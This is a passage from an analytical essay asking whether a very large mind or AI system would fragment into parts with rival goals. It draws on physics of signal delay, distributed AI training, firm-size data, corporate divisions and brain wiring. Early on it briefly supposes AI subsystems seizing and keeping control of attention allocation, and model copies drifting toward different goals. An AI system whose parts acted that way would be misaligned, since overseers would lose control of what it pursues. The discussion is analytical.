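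Kaj Sotala, who writes about the mind as a collection of subagents, makes an argument that depends more directly on size. Responding to the claim that any sufficiently complex system will have too much internal conflict to pursue a unified goal, he agrees that the problem is real but observes that people and organisations still largely act as if they had unified goals. He expects any realistic mind to keep separate subsystems, because specialised ones work more efficiently and because no central location can retrieve and process everything a large mind knows. He notes a hypothesis that separate memory networks in the human brain have to take turns sending information through a limited number of connections.

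Another commenter asked why these subsystems should count as agents. A biologist who uses the program AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape doesn't gain a second set of goals. Similarly, one central planner might hold the goal and give the other parts tasks too small to require planning far ahead. The commenter conceded that this design might be less capable than a mind with more independent parts, but thought it might pursue a stable goal more consistently. Sotala's point about limited connections supports specialisation in either design, but a specialised part need not have any objective beyond the one it is assigned.

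Sotala describes one way specialised parts could come to work against the whole. Suppose an AI gives most of its attention to a subsystem that studies nanotechnology, and that subsystem keeps working on minute details long after they have stopped being useful. The waste continues if the other subsystems can't change how the AI allocates attention, but if they can, each has an incentive to take and keep control of the allocation. This could turn an assigned objective into an independent one, but only if the subsystems value keeping their share of attention. Software that stops when its task is finished would have no reason to compete for it.

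## Physical limits on signals and bandwidth

Parts that share one objective and never compete still have to exchange signals, and no signal travels faster than light. If a system must respond as a whole within a time *t*, a signal has to be able to cross it in that time. The system can therefore be at most *ct* across, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If one edge has to send a signal to the opposite edge and wait for a reply, the maximum is half as large. A hub in the middle restores the full size, because a signal can travel from any part to the hub and back in the time light takes to cross the system once. No technology can remove this limit, but the maximum size is larger for systems that can respond more slowly.

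### Delay at four sizes

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a 3-gigahertz processor takes three steps in that time. The widths below are rounded. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| System | Width | Time for light to cross | Processor steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 3,000 |
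| Earth, along the surface | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | 200 million |
| Inner solar system, out to Mars | 3 AU | 25 minutes | 4.5 trillion |

Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes about 100 milliseconds.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses the ratio in the last column to compare different systems. He puts it at about 1 for the human brain, because a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in about a millisecond, roughly the time a neuron needs for one cycle. The whole brain takes about 100 milliseconds to respond, according to Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, which Sandberg gives as the maximum extent of a human-like mind running at normal speed. A mind spread over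 the whole planet could therefore react about as fast as a person, though its processors would run through hundreds of millions of steps while signals travelled between them.

The faster a mind thinks, the longer a signal delay seems to it. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a human, a message sent by fibre to the far side of the Earth would seem to take 28 hours. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) concludes from similar reasoning that fast thinkers must stay small. At 10 gigahertz, light travels just over an inch per step, so thinkers that need up-to-date information from one another can't be much farther apart than that. This conclusion holds only if every step needs the latest information from everywhere. Light takes thousands of steps to cross a data centre, but the processors there can still work on joint problems because each can do a lot of work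 between messages.

Millidge estimates that a mind that took minutes to hours to coordinate could have a radius of 1 to 10 AU. Light takes 17 minutes to cross a mind with a radius of 1 AU and nearly three hours to cross one with a radius of 10 AU, which would reach past the orbit of Saturn. Such a mind could decide as a whole where to build over the next century, but it would coordinate too slowly to dodge a meteorite. As in Van Zandt and Radner's models, the largest useful size depends on how quickly the relevant conditions change.

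### Size, density and heat

Packing parts closely together shortens the delays between them, but it also makes them harder to cool. Heat production grows with a system's volume, while a sphere can radiate heat only from its surface. If each cubic metre produces *P* watts and the material can stand a temperature *T*, the largest radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is a physical constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works this out for a sphere at 3,600 kelvin, about the point at which molecular matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, somewhat more than today's processors produce, the sphere could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. If it produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, the radius could be two kilometres. Pumped coolant and large radiators would allow more, but pipes take up space and push the processors farther apart.

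Running the processors more slowly also reduces heat. For one proposed kind of low-power circuit, cutting the speed to 3 percent would cut the heat by a factor of 1,000, according to the post. The sphere's radius could then grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, and it would do about 30 million times as much computing per second. A slower clock also gives signals more time to travel between steps, so each synchronised region could be about 32 times as wide. But the whole sphere would be 1,000 times as wide, so although it would compute more, it would be less synchronised, with about 32,000 times as many of these regions.

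Gravity also limits size. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight if its radius exceeded about 9,800 kilometres. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the maximum mass, which would allow more computing power but lengthen signal delays.

Two of Sandberg's imaginary computers differ greatly in signal delay and in how fast they can erase information. "Zeus" is a cold diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, and a signal takes about 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface. "Uranos" is a swarm of machines around the Sun at the Earth's distance, with an average signal delay of 660 seconds. But Uranos has far more energy and room to shed heat. Erasing information always releases some heat, and by Sandberg's figures Uranos could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus.

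Long-distance wiring takes up most of the space in Zeus, even though Sandberg gives each processing unit about 100 links and makes only one in a hundred of them long-distance. The long links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the units, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. This ratio rises in proportion to the radius, because the cables get longer as the sphere grows. Linking every unit directly to every other would take far more space. The space needed for wiring favours near-decomposability, with many short links and few long ones, even in a machine whose parts all serve one objective.

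Sandberg suggests that a large mind could cope with its delays by working in layers, as people do. Fast local systems would handle most perception and action, and slower systems covering more of the mind would step in when needed. He conjectures that more layers would allow much larger minds that were still unified at the highest level, and nothing in the physics of delay contradicts this.

### Training one model on many chips

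Developers of large AI models already face a version of this problem. In each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of text, measures its errors and adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and within a step the data must pass through the model's layers in order. Extra chips can share the work within a layer or a batch, but they can't begin a step before the previous one ends.

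Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a three-month training run could be. They assumed that each matrix multiplication, the main operation in a layer, takes at least nine microseconds, including communication between chips. Each training step of a 100-layer model needs at least 400 of these in sequence, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about two billion steps fit in three months. With four million tokens (fragments of words) per step, the run can process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations. Under these assumptions, adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in three months.

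Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, becomes a problem at a smaller scale than latency, the delay before data arrives. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that, on 2024 hardware, chips would start losing much of their time to moving data in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at that date. A developer can still speed up such a run by buying more chips and links, although each chip becomes less productive. Once latency limits the run's speed, adding chips no longer makes it faster.

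Engineering still largely determines this latency limit. Light covers 2.7 kilometres in nine microseconds, so most of the delay comes from hardware and software, and about half of it arises inside a single chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction might be possible. That would raise the limit a hundredfold, because the run could train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. But light covers only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so the width of the building would start to matter for chips that had to exchange results at every layer.

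The speed of light restricts how far better hardware alone can raise the limit, but better algorithms could raise it further. If developers could use much larger batches as models grew, the limit might be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which would take more energy than the world supplies in a year. Developers might run out of money first, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

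Developers have since had to connect chips over longer distances, partly because a single site can't supply enough electricity. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that it is technically feasible to spread a ten-gigawatt training run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

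*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that already presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the link between them a bandwidth of 136 terabits a second and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes about 0.83 milliseconds to make that trip. More fibres would increase the bandwidth, but engineers can remove very little of the delay unless they send the light through a medium in which it travels faster than in glass.

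Sites can also communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters to a hub, which combines the changes and sends back the result. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that the method tolerates several seconds of delay per exchange, long enough for a radio signal to reach the Moon and return. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later version, tested on a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training and matched its quality on standard benchmarks.

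Google researchers introduced that later version to deal with failing hardware. In conventional training, one broken chip can stop all the others. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the Google team simulated such clusters and measured how much of their time went into useful work:

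| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One synchronised group | 88% | 40% |
| Sixteen groups that don't wait for one another | 99% | 86% |

The synchronised group performs worse as it grows, as the argument for a ceiling predicts, and dividing it into sixteen groups helps a great deal. But all sixteen train copies of the same model for the same objective. The failures were simulated, and the team's real experiments used thousands of chips, so nobody has yet tested the largest sizes in practice.

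### Local decisions under a shared plan

Delay forces a large system to make some decisions locally. Suppose the delivery firm opens a depot on Mars. A reply from Earth takes between about six and 45 minutes, counting the time for the question to get there, so the depot has to decide for itself what to do about a sudden dust storm. It can still follow rules that head office sent in advance. Head office and the depot could even run copies of the same planning program, each able to predict what the other would do with the information they share. But such a plan may have to cover an enormous number of combinations of local events, as in Bernstein and colleagues' tiling game.

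An agent can't use all its distant computers to answer a rival that acts before they can consult one another, but it can station copies of itself where it expects to need them, a strategy Takahashi discusses for an agent that competes with others. The copies then face a trade-off that computer scientists describe with the CAP theorem. When the connection between copies fails, each must either stop acting or risk acting on outdated information. For example, if copies on Earth and Mars can both sell the last place on a cargo ship, they must either stop selling until the link returns or risk selling it twice. Google's training method takes the second option by letting groups keep working with slightly different versions of the model and reconcile them later.

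Selling the place twice would hurt the firm, but it wouldn't show that either depot's goals differed from the firm's. Head office could prevent it by assigning the place to one planet beforehand. Takahashi acknowledges that systems can often avoid such problems by waiting, though waiting doesn't help against a faster rival.

Small errors can also make copies drift apart. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training a very small model over a long fibre link. In one set-up, transmission errors gave each site a slightly different version of every update. The model's final error was 0.8 percent higher than with a perfect link after 40 exchanges, and 28.6 percent higher after 640. When every site was sent an exact copy of the model after every tenth exchange, the increase after 640 exchanges fell to 0.9 percent, which was within the margin of error.

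Reddy's sites all had the same training objective, so drift made them less accurate but didn't give them conflicting goals. But if a model has goals, they depend on the same parameters that drift, so copies that learned separately for years might come to pursue different things. Distance would make merging them slower, but two copies in the same room could diverge in the same way if nobody merged them.

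## Observations of companies and human teams

A signal can reach the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so the speed of light does not limit the size of any existing company. If companies have a maximum size, it must come from the people in them and how they work together.

### How large companies get

Suppose no company could function with more than 100,000 employees. Successful companies would grow until they neared that size and then stop, so a count of companies by size would show a cluster just below 100,000 and almost none above it.

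American data show no such cluster. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, used data on every tax-paying firm in the United States and found that firm sizes follow a *Zipf distribution*, meaning that the chance of a firm being larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. For every hundred firms with more than 1,000 employees, there should be about ten with more than 10,000 and one with more than 100,000.

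An earlier draft, Axtell's *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, includes the Census Bureau's counts for 1997. The second column below adds these up, starting from the largest firms. Each entry in the third column is a third of the count in the row above, because in a Zipf distribution firms above three times the size should be a third as common.

| Employees, at least | Firms | Zipf prediction from the row above |
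|---|---|---|
| 1,094 | 7,408 | |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 2,469 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 833 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 281 |
| 88,574 | 54 | 77 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 18 |
| 797,162 | 0 | 2 |

The rule works very well up to about 10,000 employees, but there are fewer of the largest firms than it predicts. Using confidential Census data, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023) also found in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* that the rule fits imperfectly, and that a *lognormal* distribution describes American firms better, even among the very largest. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, so the number of firms falls faster at large sizes than in a Zipf distribution, but there is still no maximum size. We would expect this pattern if growth became gradually harder, though it could have other causes.

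The empty bottom row didn't mark an upper limit either. Walmart now employs more than two million people worldwide and Amazon 1.6 million, according to *Amazon dethrones Walmart as the world’s biggest company by sales* (Selyukh, 2026). Walmart's American staff alone is about twice a size that no firm had reached in 1997. The defence departments of India and the United States are larger still, with nearly three million people each, including soldiers.

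More recently, *The Fortune 500 is richer than ever—and employing fewer people* (Zillman, 2026) reports that the 500 largest American companies by revenue increased their sales by 5 percent in a year, to $21 trillion, while their total headcount fell by 1 percent, to 30.5 million. The headcount fell because the companies on the list changed. The pharmacy chain Walgreens, for example, which had 252,500 employees, left the list after a private equity firm bought it. The companies that stayed on the list added about 41,000 people between them. The economist Lawrence Katz told Zillman that over the longer run large firms have outsourced labour-intensive work and gained a great deal from technology. Whether a firm is growing can therefore depend on whether its size is measured by revenue or headcount, and headcount is closer to the number of people whose work managers must coordinate.

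The largest companies have also become larger relative to the rest. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann collected tax statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018 for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). Since the early 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the top 0.1 percent has risen from 47 to 88 percent. The average corporation in that group therefore went from 470 to 880 times the size of the average American corporation. If a fixed size limit had stopped the largest companies from growing while the others grew, this ratio would have fallen.

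Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the few biggest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. The advantage of being large may therefore have grown without a similar growth in the advantage of being gigantic. Assets under one owner can also grow without more joint decision-making, as in Van Zandt and Radner's example of businesses that merge but carry on as before.

Many firms seem to grow without much joint decision-making. *Firm Growth through New Establishments* (Cao, Hyatt and colleagues, 2022) found that the average American firm grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly by adding establishments, such as shops and warehouses, rather than by putting more people in each one. This was especially true of very large firms. A chain that opens its thousandth shop has to supply it, but the shop's manager rarely needs to consult the managers of the other 999. Simon would have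 called such a chain nearly decomposable. Its size is poor evidence that a firm could grow as large if every part had to take account of every other.

### How companies grow and die

The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues have compared the growth of companies with that of animals. In a growing mammal, the energy needed for maintenance rises in proportion to body mass, but the energy supply rises only as mass to the power of 3/4. Maintenance eventually takes the whole supply, and the animal stops growing.

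West's group looked for a similar pattern in the accounts of 31,553 companies on American markets between 1950 and 2018. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) reports that net income rises as assets to the power of 0.85. A company with ten times the assets makes about seven times the profit, or 29 percent less per dollar of assets. Larger companies grow more slowly as a result, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a maximum size. Profits still increase with assets, and companies can also borrow to grow, which animals can't. A smaller set of Chinese companies showed almost the same relationship between profits and assets.

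The falling return on assets is evidence of diseconomies of scale, but it doesn't identify their cause. Williamson's control loss would lower returns, but returns would also fall if a company took its best opportunities first, or grew so large that it had to cut prices to find more customers. Zhang and colleagues mention both internal structure and competition as possible explanations. They also concentrated on profitable companies, so their main analysis would have left out any that had grown too large to make money.

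*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 public companies in North America and found that about half disappear within a decade. The risk of disappearing in a given year is roughly the same however old the company is. A study from Cambridge Judge Business School found that 19 of 1,513 British companies survived from 1948 to 2018. If half had disappeared every ten years, about 12 would have been left.

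These disappearances are weak evidence that companies eventually fall apart. In Daepp and colleagues' data, mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 percent. A company that disappears in a merger has usually become part of something bigger. The finding that the risk of disappearing is constant also concerns age rather than size, and an old company can be small.

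A company that stops growing may not have reached the limits of its organisation. The telephone company AT&T employed about a million people in the early 1980s. It broke up in 1984 because the US government had sued it for abusing its monopoly, not because its managers could no longer run it. Other companies stop growing because rivals take their customers, or because everyone who wants the product already has it. The absence of companies with ten million employees is therefore weak evidence for a limit on how large an organisation can be.

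Companies with two million employees are evidence against a low limit on size, but we see only the companies that succeeded in growing that large. For each of them, many others may have tried to expand, become unmanageable, and sold or closed the new business before anyone recorded it. Managers who foresee trouble may never try. Size and profit are also weak evidence of whether a company acts as one agent, and the few attempts to measure organisations' coherence more directly rely on people's impressions of them. We have to look inside companies to see what happens to their objectives as they grow.

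### Divisions with their own profit targets

According to the business historian Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962), most large American manufacturers in the early twentieth century had separate departments for making things, selling them and buying materials, and only the people at the top were responsible for profit. This structure worked for DuPont while it mainly sold explosives. During the First World War it began moving into paints, dyes and plastics, and salespeople who were used to selling explosives by the ton now had to sell paint in cans. DuPont lost money on paint while smaller specialists made a profit.

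Before 1921, no department at DuPont was responsible for paint as a whole, so disagreements between manufacturing and sales about paint, or any other product, went to top management. That year the company reorganised into product divisions. Each had its own factories, salespeople and accounts, and a manager who answered for its return on investment. Head office kept control of capital and appointments. Other companies followed, and the management scholar Richard Rumelt found that the share of Fortune 500 companies with product divisions rose from about 20 percent in 1949 to about 76 percent in 1969.

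Chandler thought that variety mattered more than size alone. Large copper producers, which sold similar products to similar customers, kept their central departments. This supports the argument's claim that limited capacity leads to delegation, but it also suggests that the pressure to delegate depends on how many different kinds of decision reach the top. A very large system with uniform work might have little need to delegate.

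The divisional company is the clearest case we have of an organisation splitting one objective into many. A division's profit target is both an assigned objective and a proxy objective. Suppose a division earns £20 million a year on £100 million of capital, a return of 20 percent. If capital costs the company 10 percent a year, investing another £20 million to earn an extra £3 million a year would leave the company £1 million a year better off. But the division's return would fall to 19.2 percent, so a manager judged on that figure will turn the investment down.

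Head office can correct this by charging the division 10 percent for its capital and judging it on the profit that remains. The investment then raises the division's result from £10 million to £11 million, so the manager has a reason to invest. This is the same pricing method that coordinated the two computer programs earlier, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if the price reflects every effect that one division has on another.

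In 2008 Eddie Lampert, chairman of the retailer Sears, divided the company into what became more than 30 units, each with its own president and profit statement. Mina Kimes reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2013 that the clothing unit had cut its shop staff to save money, knowing that salespeople from other units would have to cover for them. This improved the clothing unit's accounts by moving its costs to other units. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Competition and years of low investment in its shops contributed to the bankruptcy, so we can't tell how much of the decline the reorganization caused.

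The history of General Motors was the opposite of DuPont's. Its founder built it by buying car makers and leaving them largely alone. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled in *My Years with General Motors* (1964) that each division kept its own bank accounts. When head office needed money for taxes or dividends, its treasurer had to ask the divisions, which preferred to keep their cash. Buick's staff were slow to report how much they had, and would act surprised at the size of a request. In 1920 the divisions also kept buying materials beyond the limits head office had set. Car sales then collapsed, leaving General Motors with huge inventories that were losing value.

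General Motors' head office stopped all purchases until a committee had reviewed each division's needs. By 1922 it had moved the company's cash into central accounts that only the finance staff could draw on. The divisions continued to design and sell their own cars. Buick's reluctance to hand over its cash comes close to an independent objective, but head office took away the managers' ability to act on it and didn't have to change what they wanted. The company became the world's largest car maker under this arrangement, so taking back control of some decisions didn't stop it from growing.

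Wells Fargo, an American bank, acted much later. Its retail division gave branch staff demanding targets for the number of products they sold to each customer, and some staff met the targets by opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank eventually estimated that there might have been 3.5 million such accounts. A 2017 report by its independent directors found that the division's leaders had resisted outside scrutiny and played down the problem to the board. The bank's risk managers had limited power over those leaders, because Wells Fargo prided itself on letting each business run itself. The bank abolished the sales targets in 2016, after regulators fined it, and moved control of risk to head office.

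The division kept defending the target, a proxy objective, after the harm had begun to show. The report is consistent with the possibility that people who are promoted for meeting a target come to protect it, but doesn't prove it, because the division's leaders also had bonuses and reputations to protect.

Reporters and official investigators rarely look at divisions that cooperate, so cases like these show how a division can harm the whole company but not how often it happens. They also don't show that it happens more in larger companies; Sears, for example, was shrinking when its units quarreled most.

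### Lost effort and lost coordination in small teams

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to different sizes, but they can do this with small teams. The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann ran some of the first such experiments in the 1880s. He had young men pull on a rope attached to a gauge. They averaged 85.3 kilograms of force each when pulling alone, 65.0 in groups of seven and 61.4 in groups of fourteen.

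A better-known table of Ringelmann's shows a steeper fall. Each member of a group of seven contributes 56 percent of what one person does alone, and each member of a group of eight only 49 percent, so a group of eight achieves no more in total than a group of seven. That would be a limit of a kind, but not a general one, because the groups of fourteen on the rope pulled almost twice as hard in total as the groups of seven.

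Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination for the decline in each person's pull as groups grew, since people don't all pull at the same instant. They may also try less hard. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two explanations by blindfolding volunteers and telling them that others were pulling behind them. The others were actors who only pretended to pull, so there was nothing to coordinate. Volunteers who believed they were in a group of three still pulled only about 85 percent as hard as they did alone. In real groups of three the figure was about 82 percent, so reduced effort explained most of the decline.

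Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins used shouting instead of pulling in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). The volunteers wore blindfolds and headphones, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was shouting. The table gives their loudness as a share of what they managed alone:

| Group size | Believed they were in a group, but shouted alone | Shouted in a real group |
|---|---|---|
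| 2 | 82% | 66% |
| 6 | 74% | 36% |

The first column of percentages reflects lost effort only, and the gap between the columns reflects lost coordination. When the group grew from two to six, lost effort rose from 18 to 26 percentage points, while lost coordination rose from 16 to 38. Lost coordination was the larger problem in the bigger groups, and it would have remained even if everyone had tried their hardest. In a later experiment, the same researchers told volunteers that each person's voice could be measured separately even in a group, and the loss of effort disappeared. Monitoring can thus remove the loss that comes from people's own interests, at least where it is easy to see who did what.

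### Adding people to a software project

Writing software takes much more communication than pulling a rope. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New programmers need training from people who would otherwise be working, the team has to divide the work again, and the number of pairs who may need to talk rises faster than the number of people. Researchers have since tested this claim, known as *Brooks's law*, on teams of AI agents.

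For example, suppose three programmers have nine person-months of work left, so they need three more months. Their manager hires two more, and one of the original three spends the first month training them. The other two complete two person-months of work in that time. Five people then share the remaining seven, and they finish after 2.4 months in total. The new hires delay the project only if redividing the work and the extra communication take more than three person-months. This is plausible near the end of a complicated project but unlikely near the beginning of a long one. Brooks's law is therefore mostly about the extra work caused by growing quickly, since a team of five that had worked together from the start wouldn't have to spend time on the training.

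Two groups at ETH Zurich tried to measure the effect of team size itself, using records of *open-source* software, which anyone may help to write, and reached opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette and colleagues studied 164 randomly chosen projects and counted the changes made in each five-day period. Output grew on average as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each, and measured how much text each change altered. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Doubling the team cut output per member by 45 percent.

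Both results are in Maillart and Sornette (2016), *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, which argues that they conflict less than they seem. Most of Sornette's projects were small, and the gains faded once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. The gains may arise because a few developers write most of the code in open-source projects and a larger team is more likely to include one of them, not because people work well together. On Scholtes's figures, doubling the team still raised total output by about 10 percent, so they show sharply diminishing returns but no upper limit on output.

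*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested whether the choice of projects could explain why Sornette's group found increasing returns to team size and Scholtes's group found decreasing returns. It applied each group's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method showed increasing returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method showed decreasing returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects.

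Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to two choices. To reproduce Sornette's results, they had to leave out every period without a statistically strong relationship between team size and output, which removed many of the weak relationships. Scholtes's method included each project's first days, when a small team often uploads code that it wrote earlier, so small teams looked more productive than they were. Correcting both problems and using all the projects halved the gap, but increasing returns still appear in about 85 percent of projects with one method and 37 percent with the other. We still don't know whether the typical open-source project gains or loses productivity as it grows.

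Other studies that Gut and Goldman review suggest that how a team divides its work matters as well as its size. Christoph Gote and colleagues found that growth slightly helped teams of fewer than 20 people and hurt larger ones. Productivity was lower where developers more often had to change code that someone else had written, which may happen more in large teams. Goran Murić and colleagues studied projects with fewer than 20 contributors and calculated an "effective" team size that depends on how evenly people share the work. If one person in a team of ten does 91 percent of the work and the others do 1 percent each, the effective size is only about 1.6. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, in which a few programmers write most of the code and everyone else supports them. These findings suggest that a team will lose less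 productivity as it grows if few of its members need to make decisions that affect the others' work.

Whether a group works better than an individual also depends on how complex the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people, working alone or in groups of three, to assign students to rooms while following rules about who could live near whom. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account, the researchers made the task more complex by adding components and connections between them. The groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones.

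In an article by MIT Sloan, where he works, Almaatouq advises managers who need a workable solution quickly to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently. This complicates the case for a size limit, because more connections between the parts of a problem should make coordination harder, yet the benefit of working together grew even faster. The groups had only three members, though, and so three pairs of people to keep in touch, compared with 435 pairs in a group of thirty.

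## Comparisons of brains, bodies and insect colonies

Brains, bodies and insect colonies can show more clearly than organizations of employees whether growth creates rival goals, because most neurons, cells and worker ants have been part of a larger whole since they formed. Biologists can also compare brains, bodies or colonies that differ in size by a factor of thousands or millions.

### Wiring in larger brains

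The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is grey matter, which holds the bodies of neurons and most of their short connections. The white matter beneath it is mainly long fibres that link distant regions. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 species of mammal, from pygmy shrews to elephants, and found that white matter volume scales as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

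Geometry explains most of this. Suppose each piece of cortex sends out a bundle of fibres of fixed thickness. A brain with eight times the grey matter has eight times as many bundles, and because it is twice as wide, each bundle must be about twice as long. White matter then grows sixteenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 4/3. The measured exponent is a little lower because larger brains have a thicker cortex, so a given volume of grey matter has less surface for fibres to leave from.

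White matter already takes up almost half of the human cerebrum. If the exponent of 1.23 held at every size, a brain with a thousand times as much grey matter as ours would be about 83 percent white matter. Larger brains would need more white matter for each unit of grey matter, but this pattern sets no maximum size.

The exact exponent is disputed. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues measured 1.16 in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (2024), and Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues found 1.10 for 14 primate species in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (2021). At 1.10, the enormous brain would be only 67 percent white matter. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* argues that no single exponent fits all mammals.

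Even with this extra wiring, each neuron must link directly to a smaller share of the others as brains grow. If each neuron had a direct link to 1 percent of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of links. Ringo (1991) argued in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* that most of any increase in brain size would then go on wiring, and that the longer fibres would slow the brain down. The fall in direct links may make larger brains more specialised.

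Ardesch and colleagues used brain scans to test whether larger primate brains are less densely connected. They divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 50 regions and counted how many pairs of regions had a direct connection. In the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, 52 percent of pairs did, compared with 31 to 37 percent in the great apes, including humans. Connections longer than a fifth of the brain's length made up 63 percent of the total in the galago and 40 percent in humans.

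In *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class*, Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 123 mammal species and found that overall connectivity doesn't depend on brain size. AFTAU, a support group for Tel Aviv University, quotes Assaf as defining connectivity by how efficiently information travels through the network. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had better connections within them.

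An earlier calculation suggests how both results could be partly right. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, estimated that the chance of a direct link between two neurons is about 170 times lower in a human than in a rat, while the chance of a link between two cortical areas falls slowly or not at all as brains get larger. The two can differ because areas count as linked if any group of neurons in one reaches the other, and areas in a large brain contain more such groups.

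This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Ardesch and colleagues also measured links between regions. They studied far fewer species than Assaf's team, and both teams used a type of scan that can miss real connections and show false ones. The two results are also compatible if the total stays constant while the arrangement changes. Puxeddu and colleagues used the same collection of scans as Assaf's team and found that larger brains divide more clearly into modules, which are groups of regions densely connected to one another. The longest fibres in larger brains were also more likely to run between modules. Larger brains are therefore closer to what Simon called nearly decomposable systems.

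### Modules that evolve because connections are expensive

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks on a computer to test whether the need to limit wiring causes modules to form, which brain scans can't show. Each network received an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether both halves contained certain patterns. In each generation the program kept the more successful networks and copied them with random changes. Success depended only on accuracy in some runs, while in others networks with less wiring also had an advantage.

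After 25,000 generations, selection for accuracy alone had produced networks with little modular structure. When selection also favored less wiring, the networks became much more modular, and many processed the two halves of the image separately before combining the answers. The modular networks also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalizing connections also produced modules within modules. Without the penalty, networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

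These experiments support the claim that a system divides its work when coordination takes a lot of resources. They also show that this can happen without rivalry between the parts. The program scored only whole networks, so a module that did well by harming its network would have disappeared along with it. Each network was tiny, so the modules did not form because the network had reached a maximum size.

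### Delays in brains and bodies

Signals in a brain travel far more slowly than light. Ringo and colleagues calculated in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that an average insulated fibre between the left and right temporal lobes of a human brain takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. In a task that needed four crossings, signals would travel for more than a tenth of a second. They conjectured that this delay causes the neurons for tasks with fine detail and tight timing to gather in one hemisphere, and predicted that the hemispheres would be strongly specialised in the large brains of elephants and whales.

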